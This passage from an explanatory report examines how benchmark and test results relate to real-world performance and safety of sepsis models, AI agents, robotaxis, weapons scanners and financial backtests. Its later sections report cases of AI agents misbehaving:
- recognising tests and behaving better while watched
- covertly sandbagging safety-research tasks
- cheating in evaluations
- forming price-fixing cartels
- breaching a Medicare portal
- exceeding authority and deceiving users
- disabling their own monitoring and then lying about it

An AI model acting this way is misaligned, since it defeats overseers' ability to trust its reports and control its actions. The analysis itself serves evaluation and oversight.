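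The last column shows how missing data can make a result look better than it is. The model isn't reliable in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so the researchers followed Epic's advice and left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour before a count was available. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. A model that catches 60% of the remaining 70% catches only about 42% of the total.

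The alerts can also affect the result that researchers use to judge them. The study's definition of sepsis required clinicians to have ordered a culture and given antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to do both, the patient is more likely to count as a sepsis case, which makes the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk but found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new version arrived, and all four sites had already been using alerts from the old one.

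Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, avoided the problem by hiding the model's predictions from its staff. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) covers 198,494 visits there. The same predictions scored 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis the researchers used. That range is wider than the one Epic gave for its three sites.

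The overall score also included many easy cases. In 68% of visits, the patient left the emergency department without being admitted, and almost none of these patients had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, accuracy was 0.75 under the definition the model was trained on, compared with 0.89 overall. The lower figure is more relevant to a hospital that wants warnings for its wards. Dutta and colleagues found no decline in accuracy over time, but their study lasted less than six months.

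A better model also helps only the hospitals that install it. In August 2025, 95 organisations were using the second version, and more than 100 were still using the first.

### Agents in companies and the 95% claim

Few other industries publish results like these. Company case studies usually describe a single success. In one that Lorica cites, the heating and cooling equipment maker Trane Technologies reported that an agent had cut a 20-minute diagnosis to about 20 seconds. That figure came from an internal benchmark, not from measurements of technicians' working days.

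*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 306 practitioners and 20 in-depth case studies. Of the agents in use, 68% took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and 74% of teams relied mainly on people to evaluate the results. These figures come from practitioners' own descriptions, and teams whose agents had failed were less likely to take part. Even so, they suggest that companies that get an agent into use have usually given it a much narrower job than demonstrations imply.

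Lorica's examples fit this pattern. At the utility Duke Energy, agents coordinate simulations for electrical grid planning, but engineers check the output and decide what to do. At DBS Bank, 70 to 80 specialised agents work in sequence to help draft each credit memo, and staff remain responsible for its conclusions.

The most quoted figure on company deployments, that 95% of AI pilots fail, comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a 2025 report by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's NANDA project. The report drew on interviews with 52 organisations, survey answers from 153 business leaders and a review of over 300 public AI projects. It reports that 60% of organisations had evaluated an AI tool built for a specific task, 20% had piloted one and 5% had put one into production.

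By those numbers, a quarter of the organisations that ran a pilot reached production, because the 95% includes the 80% that never ran one. General-purpose chatbots did much better in the same report, with about 40% of organisations deploying them. The report also set a high bar for success, a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. Many companies don't measure that for a single tool, so a tool could have helped without being counted as a success. The sample was small and wasn't random, so the 5% is a rough estimate.

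Wood Mackenzie found that 88% of its own AI proofs of concept never reached widespread deployment. This figure is easier to interpret because it counts one company's projects, but it isn't a failure rate either. Companies run proofs of concept partly to find out which ideas to drop, and a project can also end because its budget ran out or its data weren't ready. Neither figure measures a deployment gap, because neither compares a system's test results with its results in use.

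### When use beats the test

A system can also do better for a buyer than it did in its test, as the sepsis model did at Emory and MetroHealth. Local training probably helped, but the study can't show how much, because none of the sites used the model without local training. The mix of patients may have helped too, because more of the sepsis cases at those two sites began in the emergency department, where sepsis seems easier to predict.

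People can improve the results by correcting the system's errors. If an agent gets 70% of its work right and a reviewer finds and fixes four-fifths of the errors, 94% of the finished work will be right. Benchmarks usually don't allow this review. A buyer who credits the 94% to the agent alone and removes the reviewer will go back to 70%. The reviewer's time is also part of the system's cost.

Narrowing the agent's job works without a reviewer if the buyer knows which tasks are safe. In the repeated runs by Li, Ko and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 had an average success rate of 66.5% but never failed on 47.5% of the tasks. A company that gave it only tasks like those and left the rest to staff could expect a success rate far above the benchmark average. The agent would then be doing about half the work, so a vendor that quotes the higher rate should also say how many requests the agent passes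 to staff.

Some tests are harsher than ordinary use. Anthropic's employees spent months trying to trick Claudius, and Anthropic later invited Wall Street Journal reporters to try too. They found ways to get free goods. An office whose staff only wanted to buy snacks would probably lose less money, at least until someone discovered how easily the agent can be tricked.

Model upgrades can make an old test result too pessimistic, as they did on the Remote Labor Index. In Project Vend, newer models were introduced alongside better tools and stricter procedures, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the models. When the model isn't the limiting factor, an upgrade may raise costs without improving performance. Barton's most expensive model chose no better trades than a model that cost a twenty-fifth as much.

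An upgrade can also make a system worse at a particular job. Distill Intelligence reports that Claude Fable 5 underperformed when Andon Labs tested it on Vending-Bench and formed price-fixing cartels in most runs. So when a vendor replaces the model, the buyer has a new system to test, even if the product's name and price stay the same.

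## Safety claims drawn from tests

Showing that a system is safe takes more evidence than showing that it is capable, because the failures that matter most are rare. A test with 250 tasks can measure a success rate of 80% to within about 5 percentage points, but it will probably miss a failure that happens once in 1,000 tasks, such as deleting a customer's records.

Rare failures can determine whether a product is worth buying. Suppose an agent saves $5 per task but causes a $100,000 loss once in 10,000 tasks. The losses average $10 per task, so the buyer loses a net $5 per task, even though 99.99% of tasks finish without such a loss.

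### The rule of three

If a system fails with probability p on each run, its chance of completing n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually ask how high p could be before a clean record would have less than a 5% chance of happening. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the highest plausible failure rate is:

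p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. After 300 runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 1%, or 100 failures in 10,000 uses. That is an upper limit, and the true rate could be zero. The agent in the example above breaks even at one loss in 20,000 tasks, so a vendor would need about 60,000 runs without a loss to show that it is worth its price.

A single failure in n runs raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so showing a rate below 1% would take about 470 runs. After the vendor fixes the fault and restarts testing, the earlier clean runs count only if the fix changed nothing else.

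The rule also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble the buyer's use. Running ten scenarios 30 times each produces 300 runs but provides little evidence about an eleventh scenario.

### How far a car has to drive

RAND, a US research organisation, applied this reasoning to driverless cars in 2016. *Driving to Safety*, by Kalra and Paddock, starts from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, the distance the cars would have to drive without a death to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

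| What the miles have to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than for human drivers, if no failures occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% lower than for human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The first row is a best case. A car five times as safe as a human driver would still have about a 45% chance of at least one death in 275 million miles, and would fail the test if that happened. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers can't establish safety by test driving alone. They recommend adding simulations and other methods, but expect some uncertainty to remain when the cars go on sale.

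### Waymo's record on the road

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has the longest published record of driverless operation, so that record is a good test of whether results from live use can support a safety claim. Waymo reports that by June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
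|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

The 95% figure represents 55 fewer serious crashes, which implies about three for Waymo and 58 for human drivers over the same distance. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference, although three is a small number. If Waymo was lucky, its long-run rate would still probably be at least 85% below the human one. Waymo also leaves a crash out of the serious category if it can't get the police report, so its true count could be higher. Three more serious crashes would lower the reduction to 90%.

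The percentages also depend on which human drivers Waymo uses for comparison. It uses drivers in the same counties, leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. Waymo's injury rate is slightly higher in San Francisco (0.67) than in Phoenix (0.56), but the human rate is much higher in San Francisco (6.71) than in Phoenix (1.95). The reduction is therefore 90% in San Francisco and 71% in Phoenix.

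Waymo also raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that adjustment, the overall reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%.

Waymo's advantage over human drivers in injury claims shrinks only slightly when the comparison is limited to newer cars. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, studied insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models.

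The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, did its own analysis of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The researchers removed duplicate reports and incidents too minor for an ordinary driver to report to the police. They found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes, almost the same reduction in injury crashes as Waymo reports. The results for all crashes varied by city, from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. The study still relied on crash reports from companies and on mileage that Waymo provides voluntarily. Other companies don't publish their driverless mileage, so IIHS couldn't calculate crash rates for them.

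Waymo's record doesn't yet show whether its cars cause fewer deaths. The total distance is close to RAND's 275 million miles, but RAND's figure assumes no fatal crashes. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars had been involved in two fatal crashes over about 127 million miles, though Waymo wasn't directly responsible for either. That is one fatal crash per 64 million miles, compared with about one death per 80 million miles for the average American driver. But with only two crashes, the true rate could plausibly be between one per 18 million miles and one per 525 million. Waymo agrees that it has too few miles to judge. Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, estimates that a clear comparison would take about 2 billion miles.

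Koopman also told Zipper that Waymo's cars drive about half their California miles without passengers, which leaves fewer people in the car to be hurt. Waymo replies that its injury figures include people outside the car, and that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. Airbag crashes and injury crashes both fell by 82%, so empty cars probably explain little of the reduction.

Software updates are a more serious problem. Koopman argues that companies should restart their mileage count after each major update, because a different system drove the earlier miles. Waymo (2026) reported an 82% reduction in injury crashes over 220 million miles through March. If the injury rate had doubled in the next three months, the reduction over the whole record would have fallen only to about 79%. The reduction stayed at 82%, so a doubling is unlikely, but a smaller increase in the injury rate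 could go unnoticed.

Crash counts also leave out dangerous behaviour that doesn't cause a crash. In December 2025, Waymo issued a recall because its cars kept driving past stopped school buses. The record depends partly on remote staff who help the cars in unusual situations, so a company that used the same cars with less support might not match it.

Even so, the record is good evidence that Waymo's service causes far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on ordinary streets in these cities. It doesn't establish the same for freeways or snow.

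### Tesla's comparison groups

Tesla's 2016 video showed a single drive, but the company now bases its safety claims on billions of miles. Most of those miles come from FSD (Supervised), a system in customers' cars that steers, brakes and accelerates but needs a driver ready to take over. The results measure the software and the driver together, so they can't show how safe the car would be without the driver.

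Koopman's *New Tesla FSD safety data* criticises a 2025 safety report in which Tesla claimed "7x fewer minor collisions" than the US average, a reduction of about 86%. Koopman calls the report marketing and points out that the average car in the US comparison is more than 12 years old. Newer cars have better brakes and warning systems, and their owners may drive differently.

Tesla describes a comparison with manually driven Teslas as "the most direct and statistically valid", and its *Article 39*, a summary of evidence for regulatory exemptions, makes that comparison. Cars using FSD had 48–59% fewer minor collisions and 40–69% fewer major ones than Teslas that people drove with active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking. These reductions are still large, but much smaller than 86%.

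Figures in Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026) suggest one reason for the difference. Teslas that people drove without active safety features had one major collision per 855,000 miles, compared with one per 660,000 for US drivers overall. That is 23% fewer collisions per mile without help from the software. Even the comparison within Tesla's fleet could be misleading if drivers turn FSD off when conditions become difficult.

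Tesla also runs a taxi service in Austin, and comparisons with human drivers can make its safety record look worse than it is. Fortune (2026) counted 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles. At a rate of one crash per 500,000 miles, human drivers would have had 1.6, so Fortune concluded that Tesla's taxis crashed about eight times as often.

That comparison is unfair to Tesla because the human figure appears to count crashes, whereas the Tesla figure counts vehicles in crashes. Two cars that hit each other count as one crash but two crashed vehicles. Waymo gives a US rate of 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, which would mean 2.6 over 800,000 miles and reduce Tesla's multiple to about five.

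Companies also have to report minor incidents that most people wouldn't report to the police. In IIHS's data, only 22% of crashes with self-driving systems engaged on public roads were serious enough for a typical police report. If that share applied to Tesla, about three of its 14 crashes would be that serious, close to the 2.6 for human drivers. The true share is probably higher because regulators relaxed the reporting rules for minor incidents in 2025. Based on these figures, Tesla's crash rate could be anywhere from roughly the human rate to five times that rate.

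Electrek reports that Tesla's taxis had 17 incidents between July 2025 and March 2026, all with a safety monitor present. The monitors may have prevented other crashes. A buyer considering the service without monitors would have no comparable record.

### A weapons scanner in schools

Some failures leave no record at all. If a scanner misses a knife, the school may never find out unless someone uses it.

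In 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused the security company Evolv of making false claims about its AI-powered scanners. Evolv had told schools and other venues that the scanners could detect weapons while ignoring harmless personal items. In its complaint, quoted by the digital rights group EFF, the FTC argued that the scanners detect only metal and that calling them something other than metal detectors was "solely a marketing distinction".

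Computing's *FTC moves against AI scanner company over deceptive claims* cites an incident from the complaint in which a school's scanner failed to detect a seven-inch knife that was later used in a stabbing in 2022. After officials increased the scanner's sensitivity, it had a reported "50% false positive rate", which could mean that half of its alarms or half of all its scans were false positives.

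In a school of 1,000 students, the second reading would mean stopping about 500 people every morning, and staff who search that many harmless bags may become less careful.

A weapons scanner lets too many weapons through at a low sensitivity setting and causes too many false alarms at a high one. According to Gizmodo, the FTC argued that Evolv had wrongly implied that customers could avoid this trade-off. A buyer needs both error rates at the same setting. To measure misses, someone has to carry test weapons through the scanner. By the rule of three, 300 detections in a row would show with 95% confidence that it misses at most about 1% of weapons, provided the test includes the kinds people might bring.

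Evolv agreed to a settlement, and the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) went to a federal court in Massachusetts that December. The settlement bans Evolv from making unsupported claims about its products' ability to detect weapons and requires it to let certain schools cancel their contracts, which usually last several years.

### Models that recognise tests

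A language model can sometimes detect that it is being tested. Test tasks often contain clues, such as invented company names, unusually tidy files or an obvious temptation to break a rule. If a model behaves better when it detects these clues, its test results will make it look safer than it is.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to tell test transcripts from real ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, where guessing would score 0.5. The question itself may have made the models more suspicious, and recognising a test doesn't mean that a model will act differently. But Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) reports that some kinds of bad behaviour became more common when researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test, which is some evidence that recognition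 can affect behaviour.

A model's behaviour can also depend on the stated purpose of its work. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items on coding tasks described as safety research, and about 16% on matched tasks described as research into making AI more capable. The model didn't disclose that it was underperforming, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol performed almost the same on both sets of tasks.

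Extra test runs don't solve the problem of an agent recognising when it is being tested. Suppose it recognises 90% of test runs and always behaves well in those. Then only 300 of 3,000 clean runs give evidence about its ordinary behaviour, so by the rule of three its failure rate could be as high as 1%, rather than 0.1%. A buyer can get better evidence by testing the agent on real past work, with the usual files and instructions, and by checking samples of its work after deployment.

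### Agents that cheat

Models also break rules during tests. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts a model as cheating when it goes outside a task's permitted scope or breaks its rules. AISI used another AI model to look for cheating in cybersecurity tests, without prompting any model to cheat. The Decoder reports that every leading model in the study tried to cheat. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes raised concerns about a prohibited action and then took it anyway. AISI treats its figures as minimums because the monitor may have missed some cases.

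Models can differ greatly. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 with results from 25 scenarios.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The cheating rates of two Google models differ by almost 55 percentage points, so a buyer can't judge a model by its developer and needs new safety results if the vendor switches models. These rates do not predict how often an agent will cheat at ordinary work, because that depends on how often the work gives it an opportunity.

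Even a low rate of cheating can add up when several agents share a job. If nine agents each had a 4.1% chance of cheating, independently of one another, at least one would cheat in about 31% of jobs. At 0.8%, the figure would be about 7%. These figures are only illustrations, because agents running on the same model probably wouldn't fail independently. Still, a buyer shouldn't assume that a single agent's results apply to a team.

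### Incidents outside the test

By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). In one case from June, an agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) reports that the government didn't learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident unacceptable.

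These cases show that such failures happen, but not how often. Nineteen incidents would be alarming in 1,000 runs and much less so in a billion. Waymo's crash count is informative because Waymo also publishes its mileage. A buyer of agents similarly needs to know how many tasks the agents ran, what access they had and how the vendor looked for incidents. A company that looks harder will find more, so a vendor with no published incidents isn't necessarily safer.

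METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 25 cases in which an agent both exceeded its authority and deceived someone. In five of them, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection. None of the agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from their logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case.

Buyers can't assume that monitoring will always keep working. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) describes two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. A buyer can reduce this risk by keeping the logs and monitoring software on a system the agent has no permission to change. A test of a single agent in a closed environment can't show what the agent will do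 once it has the buyer's passwords and network access.

### Teams that behave worse than one agent

Companies increasingly divide work among several agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a team behaves as safely as a single agent running on the same model. In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. Either a single agent wrote the whole program, or a manager agent divided the work among eight others.

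The instructions set goals of catching at least 95% of sepsis cases and keeping the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient, but no program could meet both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Treating 27 of them at $4,000 each and discharging everyone else at $500 would cost an average of $1,445, even if the program never treated a healthy patient. So the agents had to choose between saving money and catching more cases.

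With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the teams' programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' programs, missing about 16 or 17 more patients out of 28. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only about 1 for Sonnet 4.6 and 5 for Opus 4.1.

The pattern was different in a second task, building a news recommender, where the safety score was the share of recommended articles that weren't misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17. So a buyer can't subtract a standard amount from a single-agent safety score, or assume that a model with a small gap on one task will have a small gap on another.

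Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Each agent concentrated on its own part, so teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it would harm patients or fix it. Across the models, the share of cases caught was 24 points higher for single agents than for teams. After the researchers accounted for those three behaviours, the difference fell to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant. The AI model that labelled the behaviours was given the outcome of each run, which may have influenced its labels, although it had to support each one with a quotation. This explanation fitted the news task less well.

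Group chats and having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system and to make one agent responsible for meeting them, with permission to change any part of the program. In the sepsis task, this brought the teams back to the single-agent range. In the news task, it closed most of the gap for every model except Opus 4.6, whose teams remained 8 points behind.

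The study used only Claude models and forced a conflict between safety and business goals, so the gap may be smaller when the goals are compatible. But many real jobs involve such a conflict, and a team that neglects safety can look better on the measure a vendor advertises. A team can also complete more work than a single agent, as it did in the AWS experiment by Shu and colleagues. A vendor could therefore quote a team's result for capability and a single agent's result for safety, even though neither system had achieved both. Buyers should ask for both results from the same team, tested with the model, roles and permissions they will use.

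### When testing works

Tests sometimes stop an unsafe product from reaching customers. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after internal safety tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

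OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and it had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tracker. Nobody outside OpenAI has published comparable results for GPT-6.1 Astra, so this doesn't prove that the delay made the later model safer. But safety tests are meant to catch problems before release, and OpenAI found one and gave up a planned launch because of it.

A failed safety test is usually stronger evidence than a passed one. A model that detects a test can behave better than it would in normal use, but it is unlikely to behave worse. A pass may mean that the model is safe, that the test was too short to catch a rare failure, or that the model behaved well only because it detected the test. So a buyer should ask a vendor which results would have stopped the release, whether it set those limits before testing, and whether any of its products has ever failed.

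## Legal rules on performance claims

US regulators have special rules for advertising backtests but none for advertising benchmark scores. A company that sells coding agents or service agents mostly has to follow the general law on deceptive advertising, and it can use its contract to disclaim much of what it advertised.

### Backtests in investment advertising

The SEC's *Investment Adviser Marketing* (2021) contains the Marketing Rule, which governs how registered investment advisers advertise in the US. Under this rule, results count as hypothetical performance if no actual portfolio of the adviser achieved them. The SEC's *Notice of Filing of a Proposed Rule Change* (2026) lists three kinds: results from model portfolios, backtests over periods when the strategy wasn't in use, and targeted or projected returns. An adviser can advertise them only if it meets three conditions:

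- It has policies designed to ensure that the results are relevant to the likely finances and investment goals of the intended audience.
- It gives that audience enough information to understand the criteria and assumptions behind the results.
- It also explains the risks and limitations of using the results to make investment decisions.

The SEC wanted advertisements containing backtests to reach only investors with the resources to analyse the results and the expertise to understand their limits. An adviser can't assume that every visitor to its website has both, so the SEC's rule keeps most backtests out of public advertising.

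Advisers must also avoid untrue statements and material omissions, as Dechert's *SEC Adopts Modernized Investment Adviser Marketing Rule Governing Advertisements and Solicitation* (2020) explains. They must reasonably expect to be able to substantiate their factual claims if the SEC asks. But the rule doesn't expressly require them to disclose how many versions they tested or to calculate a deflated Sharpe ratio. Leaving out 500 failed versions could be a material omission, but the SEC would have to argue that in each case.

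These conditions don't apply when an adviser sends hypothetical results in reply to an unsolicited request, or shows them one-on-one to an investor in a private fund it advises. Laws against fraud still apply in both cases.

### Titan's 2,700% return

The SEC first enforced the amended rule against Titan, which sold investment strategies to the public through a mobile app. According to the SEC (2023), Titan's website advertised "annualized" results as high as 2,700% for its crypto strategy. The advertisements didn't mention that this figure assumed the strategy's first three weeks of performance would continue for a whole year.

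A gain of 2,700% turns $100 into $2,800, or 28 times the original amount. A year contains about 17.3 three-week periods, so with compounding, the gain g in each period has to satisfy (1 + g)^17.3 = 28, which makes g about 21%. A 21% gain in three weeks isn't extraordinary for a volatile asset like crypto, but almost nothing repeats it 17 times in a row.

Annualising a short record also magnifies luck. A 10% gain over three weeks becomes an annualised return of about 420%, and a 10% loss becomes an annualised loss of about 84%. The standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio is approximately 1 when estimated from one year of data and 4.2 when estimated from three weeks, so a three-week estimate is almost useless as evidence of skill.

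Titan settled without admitting or denying the findings. It agreed to pay $192,454 in disgorgement and interest, plus an $850,000 penalty that would go to affected clients. The case also covered other violations, such as conflicting statements about who held clients' crypto assets, so these amounts weren't only for the 2,700% claim.

In September 2023, three weeks after announcing the Titan case, the SEC announced settlements with nine more advisers that had advertised hypothetical performance on their websites without the required policies. The nine paid $850,000 in total. *Hybrid RIAs to get a head start on FINRA performance projections rule* (Almazora, 2026) reports that the SEC fined another five firms for the same failure in 2024.

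It is much easier to prove that an adviser lacks the required policies than that its backtest is overfitted. An adviser can break the rule by posting an honest backtest on its website, and can meet the three conditions with an overfitted one if it picks the right audience and explains its assumptions. The rule therefore does more to limit who relies on backtests than to improve them.

### A standard warning for futures

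Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) Rule 4.41 lets people who run futures funds or advise on futures trading show simulated results to any audience, but only with a prescribed warning.

The warning in LegalFix's *Section 4.41* says that simulated results "have certain inherent limitations". It adds that the trades never took place, that the results may not properly account for problems such as a lack of buyers or sellers, and that people design simulated trading programs with the benefit of hindsight. Firms can instead use a warning written by the industry's self-regulator, the National Futures Association. In that version, firms with less than a year of trading experience must also tell customers that there are no actual results to compare with the simulation.

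The CFTC originally proposed banning simulated results, but adopted a less restrictive rule after hearing objections. Its *Advertising by Commodity Pool Operators, Commodity Trading Advisors, and the Principals Thereof* (2007) clarified that the warning in written material must be prominent and right next to the results.

Customers who read the warning learn that hindsight can inflate backtests. But the wording is the same whether the adviser tested one strategy or 10,000, so it can't help anyone tell a good backtest from a bad one.

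### Brokers and projected returns

Brokers have faced stricter rules than advisers. FINRA, the industry body that regulates US brokers under the SEC's supervision, generally bans them from predicting or projecting performance. In February 2026 it proposed an exception for projections and targeted returns, with conditions similar to those in the Marketing Rule.

The exception does not cover backtests, so a broker can't use it to show customers what a strategy would have earned over the past ten years. The broker may, however, be able to use that backtest as one factor in projecting the strategy's future earnings. A 2023 version of the proposal would have prohibited that use. The 2026 notice drops the prohibition but warns that backtests can be unreliable, citing the 2014 paper by Bailey, Borwein and colleagues on how overfitting affects later performance.

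Several industry groups wanted FINRA to allow backtests too. *Response to Comments* (Savage, 2026), FINRA's reply, summarises their arguments. The groups said that a backtest may be the best evidence available for a new strategy, which has no live record. They also said that professional investors already rely on backtests, and that it makes little sense for a client to see one from an adviser but not from a broker selling the same product. One group added that FINRA was relying on old studies and that researchers had since found better ways to validate backtests. FINRA replied that the request was outside the scope of its proposal and took no position on its merits.

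FINRA made other concessions in June. Its original proposal required brokers to have a reasonable basis for their assumptions, keep records supporting them, and disclose whether a projection was net of fees and why actual results might differ. The amendment removed all of these as express requirements and added a duty to keep records of where each projection came from.

In February, FINRA called the reasonable-basis requirement "foundational" because without it projections could be based on guesswork. By June, it considered the requirement unnecessary because its general standards already ban exaggerated or misleading claims. Savage writes that FINRA couldn't identify an unreasonable projection that would comply with those standards. That may be true, but an inspector can more easily check for a file of supporting evidence than decide whether a projection was fair.

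The dropped fee disclosure could also matter to investors. If a strategy meets its target of 8% a year before fees and charges 2% a year, $10,000 would grow to about $17,900 over ten years, instead of the $21,600 that the 8% figure implies. The investment writer Gayed (2026), in *The SEC Just Let Brokers Put a Target Return in Writing*, supports the exception but would have kept this disclosure. Leaving out fee information could still break FINRA's general standards if it misleads investors about fees.

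The SEC approved the amended rule on 15 October 2026, according to its *Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) Rulemaking* page. FINRA had said it would announce the start date in a separate notice after approval. Brokers generally won't be able to send projections to a mass audience. Chief Investment Officer's *Broker/Dealer Firms Receive Green Light on Projecting Investment Performance, Targeted Returns* reports that state securities regulators wanted stronger protection for individual investors, including policies to ensure that those investors had the expertise to understand projections.

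Brokers often pass on projections from fund managers. Almazora reports that FINRA doesn't generally expect brokers to verify every assumption behind these projections, but does expect them to evaluate the source and consider whether the available information supports them. A company that resells another developer's AI agent faces no equivalent rule about benchmark scores.

### The FTC and substantiation

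Outside finance, the FTC can act against deceptive claims about most products. Under its substantiation requirement, a seller must have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it, so a test that confirms the claim later isn't enough. If an advertisement refers to a particular kind of evidence, such as laboratory tests, the seller must have that evidence.

The wording of a claim determines what evidence a vendor needs. A vendor that says its agent scored 80% on SWE-bench Verified could support the claim with a complete test record. If it says the agent fixes 80% of customers' bugs, it would need evidence about customers' bugs, and a benchmark made up mostly of small, tidy problems probably wouldn't be enough.

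The FTC brought a case against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98% accurate. The law firm Fisher Phillips reports that the tool was about 53% accurate in tests on non-academic text. Workado had told customers that it developed the tool using varied material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but according to the FTC, the company had trained or fine-tuned the underlying model mainly on academic writing.

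Both figures could be accurate for the text they cover. If the tool was 98% accurate on academic writing, a customer with equal amounts of academic and other text would get about 76% accuracy overall. Workado allegedly advertised a narrow result as if it applied to all text.

The FTC made its order against Workado final in August 2025. Workado can keep selling its detector, but it must have competent and reliable evidence for any claim about the detector's effectiveness, keep the test data behind such claims, notify customers about the case and send the FTC compliance reports.

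Air AI sold conversational AI services, and licences to resell them, to entrepreneurs and small businesses. The FTC alleged that the company falsely told these customers they were likely to make substantial earnings, misrepresented how well its services performed and failed to honour refund guarantees. The company and its owners agreed to settle in March 2026. The proposed order bans them from selling business opportunities and from making earnings claims without adequate evidence.

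The order includes an $18 million judgment, but the operators have to pay only $50,000 because they can't afford the rest. So a business that buys an agent because of a false claim may get very little back, even if the FTC reaches a settlement.

### A narrower approach since 2025

The FTC has become less willing to restrict AI products themselves, but it still pursues false claims about them. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) traces this change to an executive order that President Trump signed in January 2025 and to the AI Action Plan that followed in July. Under the plan, the FTC was to review its earlier investigations and orders and seek to change or cancel any that unduly burdened AI innovation.

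In December 2025, the FTC cancelled its order against Rytr, which sold an AI writing tool that could produce customer reviews. The FTC had originally treated the tool as unlawful partly because customers might use it to write fake reviews. It later decided that the complaint hadn't described a violation, because it didn't allege that Rytr had written deceptive marketing itself or had reason to know that its customers would.

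The same reasoning wouldn't protect a vendor that lies about what its product can do. DiResta describes a recent case about "Active Listening", an advertising service that supposedly used AI to target people based on conversations their devices had picked up. The FTC alleged that the service didn't use voice data and that the sellers were reselling email lists from data brokers. Three companies agreed to pay a total of $930,000.

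On 1 July 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement on companies that deliberately make AI systems less accurate. The agency argues that customers reasonably expect these systems to be designed to give truthful and accurate answers, so a company may be deceiving them if it secretly designs its system to put another goal first. Misrepresenting how often a system gives wrong answers can also break the law, though a wrong answer doesn't necessarily do so.

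That last point is the most relevant to performance claims. A vendor that advertises a 2% error rate when it knows the rate is 20% could be deceiving its customers, even though every AI system makes mistakes. It is much less clear whether the statement would affect a vendor that publishes a true benchmark score but omits worse ones.

The FTC also warns that companies can't correct customers' expectations with a disclosure hidden in fine print or terms of service. However, the proposal concerns the undisclosed goals of AI systems and doesn't require vendors to publish accuracy figures.

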